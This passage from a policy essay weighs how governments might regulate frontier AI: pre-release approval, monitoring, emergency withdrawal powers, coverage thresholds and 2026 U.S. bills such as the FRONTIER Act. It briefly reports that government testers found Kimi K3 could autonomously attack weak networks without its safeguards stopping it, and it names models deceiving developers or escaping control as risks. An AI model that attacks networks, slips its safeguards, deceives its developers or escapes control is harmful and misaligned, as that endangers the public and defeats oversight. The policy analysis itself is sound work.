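Removing dangerous material roughly doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But the released model still solved more than twice as many tasks as Kimi K3, perhaps because general programming skill also helps with hacking. An attacker could use DeepSeek's model instead, or try to train the missing knowledge back into Kimi. Removing the material is worthwhile if it makes attacks harder, but here it offset only a small part of the gain in ability from one model to the next.

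Governments had a chance to examine Kimi K3 before its weights came out. Moonshot released the hosted version on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, British and American government testers reported that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once it had initial access. It completed a simulated attack in one of ten attempts, and its safeguards did not stop it from trying (UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026)). It was well behind the best American models.

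Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights as planned, under a restrictive licence, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. Such a licence may influence companies with lawyers but won't deter criminals. Britain's AI Security Institute warns that the growing hacking skills of open-weight models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse", The Decoder reports.

A government could require developers to host a model for several months before publishing its weights. Real users would reveal some of its faults while the developer could still fix or withdraw it. The 11 days of hosting planned for Kimi K3 were enough for a preliminary test but probably too few to learn much from ordinary use. A required hosting period would delay the researchers and small companies that benefit from open weights, and a government could enforce it only against developers under its jurisdiction.

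Stolen weights are in some ways worse than openly released ones, because the thief will try to hide the copy and nobody else gets the benefits of open release. If a foreign intelligence service had stolen Mythos 5, Lutnick's order would have cut off hospitals and security teams while the thief kept using it. Bloomberg reporters wrote that fear of such theft may have been one of Washington's wider concerns (Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026)). Distillation can also pass on abilities that remain in use after the original model is withdrawn. The president's science adviser accused Moonshot of using Fable's answers to improve Kimi K3. If he was right, withdrawing Fable could not undo those improvements.

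### What a withdrawal power needs

In *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (2026), Martijn Rasser of the policy organisation SCSP proposes an emergency procedure for hosted models. After a credible report of an acute threat, an independent agency would have 72 hours to check the report and could then issue a temporary order. The order would lapse unless the agency had independent confirmation and a written decision within 30 days. Courts could review the result.

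The law first has to define a trigger. For ordinary products this could be a number of confirmed injuries, but for a frontier model it must include evidence of danger before anyone is hurt. After the June shutdown, Anthropic and several other companies began drafting a scale for ways past a model's safeguards. It would measure:

- how much a method adds to what an attacker can already do with other tools
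- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how much work an attacker needs to put in
- how easily others could find the method

A regulator could set a single score for all developers, above which it may act. The companies shouldn't set that threshold themselves, because Anthropic, for example, would benefit from a scale that gave the June report a low score.

The response should also depend on what the agency finds. Rasser suggests these steps:

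| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| A narrow way past the safeguards | A repair and monitoring |
| Moderate help with misuse | Conditions on release, narrower access and better records |
| A high-risk ability whose safeguards people can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access and compulsory repairs |
| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order and a classified review |

The company that reports a weakness may be a competitor, so someone else must confirm the evidence. Rasser thinks the new agency could do this within 72 hours because it would be checking one specific claim about a model it had already tested. He would build the agency on CAISI, which had carried out more than 40 evaluations by July. But he writes that CAISI can't do the job yet because it has only about 30 staff and too little money. Rasser puts the burden of proof on the government throughout. A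 legislature could instead let officials act on a credible report for the first three days and require stronger proof after that.

Officials need less evidence to start a shutdown than to continue one, which supports a short time limit. Suppose a shutdown costs users $20 million a day, and there is a 1% chance that the weakness would otherwise lead to a $10 billion attack. The expected loss from leaving the model online is $100 million. A three-day shutdown costs $60 million, so it is worth ordering if the agency can find out in that time whether the danger is real. An 18-day shutdown with no such check costs $360 million, which is too much unless the chance of an attack is above 3.6%.

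An appeal also has to be quick. Legion sued 11 days into the shutdown, and the government lifted the controls a week later, so an ordinary lawsuit would probably have taken too long to help. The law could require a judge to hear the developer within a few days. The judge could examine classified evidence in private, as long as the developer got a summary detailed enough to answer.

Finally, users need some continuity. An order could block only the dangerous function, much as Fable 5 now passes blocked requests to an older model. If that isn't safe, the agency could let hospitals and security teams keep supervised access from the first day. Lutnick's list of approved organisations did something similar, but only after two weeks and for organisations in the United States. Companies that build on a hosted model can also prepare for a shutdown by testing a substitute. Before sending patients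 to a substitute, the maker of the medical chatbot would need to know that the substitute recognises a heart attack.

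## Which design fits which level of risk

If officials can stop a harmful AI system quickly and its victims can recover, a government has little reason to require approval before release. The case for approval gets stronger as the potential harm gets larger and harder to undo. It also depends on how well the tests work and how much people would lose from the delay.

### When approval is worth the delay

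Approval is worthwhile if it prevents more harm than it causes. For an average product that companies submit, this means:

chance of danger × share of dangerous products that tests catch × loss > cost of delay + cost of wrongful refusals

The two cases below use invented figures and leave out wrongful refusals for the moment.

| | Hiring software | Frontier model with an irreversible weapons risk |
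|---|---|---|
| Chance that it is dangerous | 5% | 0.5% |
| Share of dangerous products that tests catch | 60% | 50% |
| Loss if a dangerous one goes on sale | $20 million a year | $500 billion |
| Average loss that approval prevents | $0.6 million in the first year | $1.25 billion |
| Cost of delay | $3 million | $1 billion |
| Result | Approval loses $2.4 million | Approval gains $250 million |

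Monitoring works better for the hiring software. If it stops the harm after two months, it prevents ten-twelfths of the expected $1 million loss, or about $0.83 million, without delaying the product. Adding approval would then prevent another $0.1 million, all of it in the first two months.

Two months is optimistic, though, because bias in hiring is hard to detect. A biased tool that went unnoticed for five years would do $100 million of damage, and approval would just break even. Making vendors pool results from many employers would reveal bias sooner and cost much less than delaying every product.

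For the frontier model, approval before release is worth the delay only if the tests catch more than 40% of dangerous models. If they catch only 30%, approval prevents $0.75 billion of expected loss, which is less than the delay costs.

Wrongful refusals could also change the answer. If examiners mistakenly refuse 5% of safe models, and each mistake costs the public $5 billion, the average cost rises by about $250 million, which cancels almost the whole gain.

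Monitoring prevents very little of the $2.5 billion expected loss if the first sign of danger is the attack itself. If researchers discovered the danger in one in five such models before anyone misused it, and the developer could then withdraw the model, monitoring would reduce the expected loss to $2 billion. Approval would prevent half of that remaining loss, or $1 billion, which equals the cost of the delay. A developer can't withdraw a model after publishing its weights, so approval would still prevent $1.25 billion of the expected loss from an open-weight model. On these figures, approval is easier to justify for open-weight models than for hosted ones.

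Both sides can get the answer they want by changing one input. If the chance of disaster is 0.1%, approval of the frontier model costs four times as much as it saves. If the disaster would cost $5 trillion, approval prevents $12.5 billion in expected losses, far more than the $1 billion cost of delay. Nobody can measure the chance or the cost of a disaster well. Researchers can measure how many planted dangers the tests catch, so that is the easiest part of the dispute to settle.

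The rule also leaves out how people respond to it. Developers may repair dangerous models before applying, as Carpenter and Ezell expect, which would make approval more valuable than it appears in the table. However, refusing to approve a model prevents no loss if the attacker can use a different one.

### Each camp's choice

The next table orders risks from minor and reversible to catastrophic and irreversible. It shows what supporters of each design would probably choose, judging by their arguments, and the best reason to disagree.

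| Risk | Supporters of approval | Supporters of safe harbours | Supporters of monitoring | Strongest dissent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor and reversible: a shop's chatbot gives the wrong opening hours | Ordinary consumer law | Ordinary consumer law | Complaints and corrections | Small losses add up across millions of users, and nobody sues over them |
| Moderate and hard to notice: hiring software marks down older applicants | Evidence of fairness before sale | Protection for vendors that pass an outside audit | Compulsory data collection, with fines and recalls | Employers get the benefit and applicants bear the errors, so adding up costs may hide an injustice |
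| Serious, but limited to individuals: a medical chatbot misses a heart attack | Certification for medical use | A presumption of reasonable care if a verifier tested for the fault | Injury reports and quick repairs | Delay also harms patients who have no doctor |
| Very large, but within a big company's means: a model helps with a $5 billion cyberattack | Tests before release and a power to refuse | Protection that shrinks as the harm grows | Early access for defenders and emergency orders | Criminals may have another model that works as well |
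| Catastrophic and irreversible: a model helps someone start a pandemic | A licence, with doubt counting against release | Little or no protection, though Illinois's SB 3444 would grant it | Emergency powers that officials can use before anyone is hurt | The tests may be too weak to tell dangerous models from safe ones |

Supporters of the three designs hardly disagree about low-risk systems such as a shop's chatbot. Safe harbours best suit medium-risk systems such as medical chatbots, because a verifier can measure how often the chatbot recognises an emergency. But the threat of lawsuits already works fairly well for these systems, so a legislature should offer only modest protection from liability, and only for faults the verifier tested for.

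Most of the disagreement is about the last two rows. Giving defenders a short preview of a model lowers the possible loss from a large cyberattack, even if the government never refuses to approve a model's release. Nobody can prepare as quickly for a new pathogen, so the power to refuse is more useful there, provided the tests are good enough.

### Deciding what to cover

Legislators have to decide which rules apply to which products before anyone knows how dangerous the products are, so they need to use something they can observe as a stand-in for danger.

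Rules for frontier models often use a threshold based on training compute, because a company can estimate it before training starts. But Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that no research shows that models become especially dangerous at 10²⁶ operations. They give the example of OpenAI's o1-mini, a small 2024 model trained to reason before answering. It beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below that threshold. Models of this kind also improve when they get more time to reason about a question, and a threshold based on training compute doesn't account for that improvement.

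Compute is also hard to count. Legislators would have to decide whether to include failed training runs, or the compute one model uses to write training data for another. Two states could set the same threshold and still cover different models, and companies could adjust their methods to stay just under it.

A revenue threshold is easier to check and exempts start-ups. However, revenue measures a company's size, and a laboratory can train a dangerous model before it has sold anything.

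The EU mostly sorts AI systems into risk levels by their intended use. This works well for hiring software, but poorly for a model that might deceive its developer during training, before it has any users. Rules based on use can also cover too much. HB 1709, a 2025 Texas bill, would have required risk assessments for AI systems that materially affected decisions such as hiring. Ball and Ramakrishnan think it might have covered a business that advertised a job on social media, because an algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement.

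A regulator can learn more about the danger from a model's measured abilities than from any of these. But experts dispute the tests, and nobody can run them before the model exists. A law that applies only to models with known dangerous abilities also gives developers a reason not to look for them.

Finally, a law can define risk by the size of the harm, as SB 53 does with its threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. This works for lawsuits, where a court can count the victims, but before release someone has to predict the number. The definition also leaves out 100 separate frauds of $50 million each, even though they would total $5 billion.

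A legislature could use compute or spending to decide which developers must test their models, and use the test results to decide which models need approval. This would stop developers from avoiding regulation by choosing not to look for dangerous abilities.

### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan prefer *entity-based regulation*, in which a law applies to companies with certain characteristics and can cover all their risky activities. Their sample wording covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion developing advanced general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one.

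The United States regulates many banks and insurers largely at the level of the company, while the FDA mainly regulates individual drugs. Ball and Ramakrishnan explain that a drug maker rarely does anything that makes a pill more dangerous after it leaves the factory, but a bank's mistakes can suddenly make a safe financial product risky. They think frontier AI developers are more like banks.

Some risks at an AI company don't come from any single model. A spy could steal a new training method, or an employee could sabotage the company's security. Hundreds of small models working together might be as dangerous as one large one. A company might own a powerful model without knowledge of pathogens and a weaker one with it, and someone could use them together. An inspector who looked only at models above a compute threshold could miss all of these risks.

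Company spending changes more slowly than training methods, so legislators would not have to update a spending threshold as often. But training keeps getting cheaper, and a $1 billion threshold would eventually miss small companies able to build dangerous models. The threshold works best while new dangers appear first at the largest developers, where a government can study them before they spread.

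The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan bill from July, combines compute with company size. Its tests of size include a developer's affiliates and cover the previous 36 months:

| Developer | Conditions | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model it deploys; report critical incidents within 72 hours |
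| Large frontier | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; hire an auditor every year to check compliance |
| Very large frontier | Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed IVO to judge whether its precautions are adequate |

In a press release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Representative Scott Franklin, a co-sponsor, said that tying the rules to AI spending would save smaller companies from unnecessary red tape. But a developer counts as large only if it meets both the spending and revenue conditions, so a laboratory that spent $20 billion and sold nothing would not qualify.

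Officials could raise these thresholds but not lower them. The bill requires them to consider gains in training efficiency, which would usually be a reason to lower the compute threshold. If a dangerous model became cheap to train, Congress would have to pass another law to cover its developer.

### Federal proposals in 2026

Most of the federal proposals from 2026 combine outside checks with some power to intervene. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, is closer to an approval system. It would make developers above a compute threshold submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before release, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*.

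The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a June discussion draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) license independent verification organisations (IVOs). Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million would have to hire one. The draft's standard resembles the rule at the start of this section, requiring a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, considering the probability and size of both. The draft gives no method for weighing a useful chatbot against a small chance of a pandemic, so CAISI and the IVOs would have to choose the numbers.

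Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI thinks the draft contains the best federal framework for frontier AI so far, partly because it would let federal officials set minimum standards for audits and safety documents, which today can be very thin. But Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, finds a gap in enforcement, because a developer could be fined for not hiring an IVO or for withholding records, but perhaps not for ignoring the IVO's advice. Industry critics instead called the audits "aggressive", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

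The FRONTIER Act, which followed in July, kept the IVOs and added a power to stop a model. An IVO that finds an *imminent catastrophic risk* would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary could then act in stages:

- A provisional order needs only a preliminary decision that the risk exists, and lasts up to 45 days. The developer gets a chance to respond first unless the danger is too urgent.
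- The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request. The government has to justify the order.
- A final order needs written findings. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with new findings.

An order could restrict training and internal use as well as release. It would have to state the conditions for lifting it, and anyone who wilfully violated it could go to prison for up to 10 years. Such an order would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk, so export controls could not be improvised for that purpose again.

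However, courts could review a provisional order only if the Secretary later issued a final one, except on constitutional claims. The June export controls lasted 18 days, so a similar shutdown could end without a judge examining the evidence.

The bill is also not precautionary, because the Secretary would have no grounds to stop a model if an IVO couldn't tell whether it was safe. The bill states no penalty for ignoring an IVO's advice about a less urgent fault, although officials could write rules that make some corrections compulsory.

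Both House texts protect IVOs from lawsuits, whereas Ohio's bill would protect the companies they verify. After a catastrophe, victims could sue an IVO only for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. This protection might persuade small auditors to accept dangerous work, but a careless IVO would mainly risk losing its licence. The FRONTIER Act sets fairer terms for losing a licence than the June draft did. An IVO whose client's model proved unsafe would keep its licence if it had reported the fault and recommended an adequate repair that the client didn't make.

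### Who should be able to block a model?

Senate negotiators discussed another combination in September. They wanted to make developers responsible for designing safe products, according to *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reported that developers would owe a duty of care to prevent catastrophic risks and that the government could block some models it judged unsafe. A company could challenge that decision in federal court.

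The Commerce Secretary might also be able to ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Officials could then examine a developer's precautions before any harm occurred, whereas an ordinary negligence case examines them only after someone has been hurt.

John Thune (the Republican majority leader), Ted Cruz (who chairs the Commerce Committee) and Amy Klobuchar (a Democrat) negotiated in the AI safety talks. Klobuchar wanted developers to test their models with government experts, and who should run the tests became a main point of dispute. Gold (2026) reported on 11 September, in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, that the senators disagreed about how far to go. The talks had stalled by 29 September, according to Everett and Gold (2026) in *Bipartisan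 AI safety talks stall out in Senate*.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, released a framework for catastrophic AI risks. On the same day, a House Democrat released a draft bill to make it easier to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. Congress could adopt both kinds of measure, since Shavell's work suggests that safety rules and liability usually work better together.

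Anthropic's draft bill would make a model harder to block than the FRONTIER Act would. *Politico* published the confidential draft on 16 October, after the company had been circulating it in Congress. According to Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, the risk would have to be foreseeable, imminent and as large as the catastrophes in California's law, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would then have to persuade a federal court to block the model.

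Requiring a court hearing first protects a company from arbitrary orders, and Anthropic listed it as an option in its June framework. But the government must then prove its case when officials know least. The FRONTIER Act lets the Secretary issue an order first and justify it later, which makes more sense if the harm could be irreversible.

Critics also attacked the draft's rules for evaluators, who would register with the government but wouldn't need a licence. Bullock warned that evaluators would compete to offer the easiest checks at the lowest price. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Anthropic replied that its wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. New wording on state laws would not by itself address the complaints about evaluators or the power to block models.

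The proposals also differ in how many state laws they would override, known as *preemption*:

| Proposal | Outside checks | Who could block a model | State laws it would override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft | IVOs licensed by CAISI | Nobody has an express power | Those "specifically regulating" AI development, for three years |
| FRONTIER Act | IVOs licensed by the Commerce Department, for the largest developers | The Commerce Secretary | Those on disclosure, outside audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk |
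| Senate draft | In dispute | The government, subject to challenge in court | Some AI laws |
| Anthropic's October draft | Registered evaluators without licences | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asks | Some laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reports |

Bullock opposed the June draft as written because its preemption was so broad. Courts might judge a state law by its practical effect, so the draft could override a law on selling chatbots if companies could comply only by changing how they trained the chatbots. The FRONTIER Act is much narrower, but its preemption has no end date. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws as targets of that preemption.

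In June, Anthropic asked Congress not to block state rules without a "rigorous" federal law, the Miami Herald reported. In September, a coalition went further in a letter published by ARI (2026), asking senators to set binding federal standards, require independent audits and let states add stricter rules.

None of these proposals had become law by late October. The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) went to two House committees on 23 July, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further action in early September. On 20 October, Stanciuc still described it as the main AI safety bill before Congress.

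### Why safe harbours are most contested for catastrophes

Legal protection weakens deterrence only a little if a catastrophe would bankrupt the developer anyway, but much more if the developer could pay for the damage. Suppose a developer could spend $20 million to halve a 1% chance of a $5 billion cyberattack. If it would have to pay for the damage, the precaution saves it $25 million on average, so it has a reason to act. With complete immunity, the precaution saves it nothing in damages, and the public depends on the verifier to think of the same precaution and insist on it.

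A liability safe harbour gives developers little reason to do more to prevent a disaster too large for them to pay for, because the protection is worth little to them in that case. It also relies on verifiers' tests, which are weakest for risks such as a model escaping human control.

A legislature could still reward verification without taking anything away from victims, by offering developers faster reviews or by lowering fines for faults they report themselves.

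### Tightening the rules as evidence arrives

A government can change its design over time. It could start by requiring frontier developers to test their models and report incidents, while keeping an emergency power to stop a model. It could then require approval for one risk at a time, as evidence about each risk improves.

The law could set the conditions for this in advance. For biological weapons, for example, it might require that models give novices substantial help they can't get elsewhere, and that examiners catch a stated share of dangerous models in a blind trial. Based on the figures in the first table, that share would need to be more than 40%. Setting the conditions early would give developers time to prepare and make it harder for officials to single out one company.

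Better tests and faster reviews could both make approval worthwhile at a lower level of risk. If examiners caught 50% of dangerous models instead of 30%, approval would prevent another $500 million of expected loss per model. If faster reviews halved the $1 billion cost of delay, approval would be worthwhile even with tests that caught only 30%. A government could also reduce that cost by letting hospitals and security teams use a new model under supervision during the review.

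The choice is hardest when the evidence of danger is strong but the tests are poor. Examiners would know that some models were dangerous but not which ones. Approving models one by one would achieve little, so the government would have to choose between restricting every model above some level of ability and relying on emergency powers. Supporters of precaution would restrict them all, while critics would object that everyone would lose the benefits of those models.

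Rules should also be able to loosen. The main frontier provisions of the June House draft would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them. Expiry would force a review, but it could also remove useful rules whatever the evidence showed. Alternatively, the law could require officials to publish the test results and incident records each year, and to end the approval requirement for a particular risk if that requirement no longer passes the cost test.

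Any such plan needs examiners before the conditions for approval are met. Bullock argues that the federal government can't build this expertise in days or even months, and should start now because it may need stronger powers within a few years. So even a government that expects to rely on monitoring has reason to hire people who could run an approval system.
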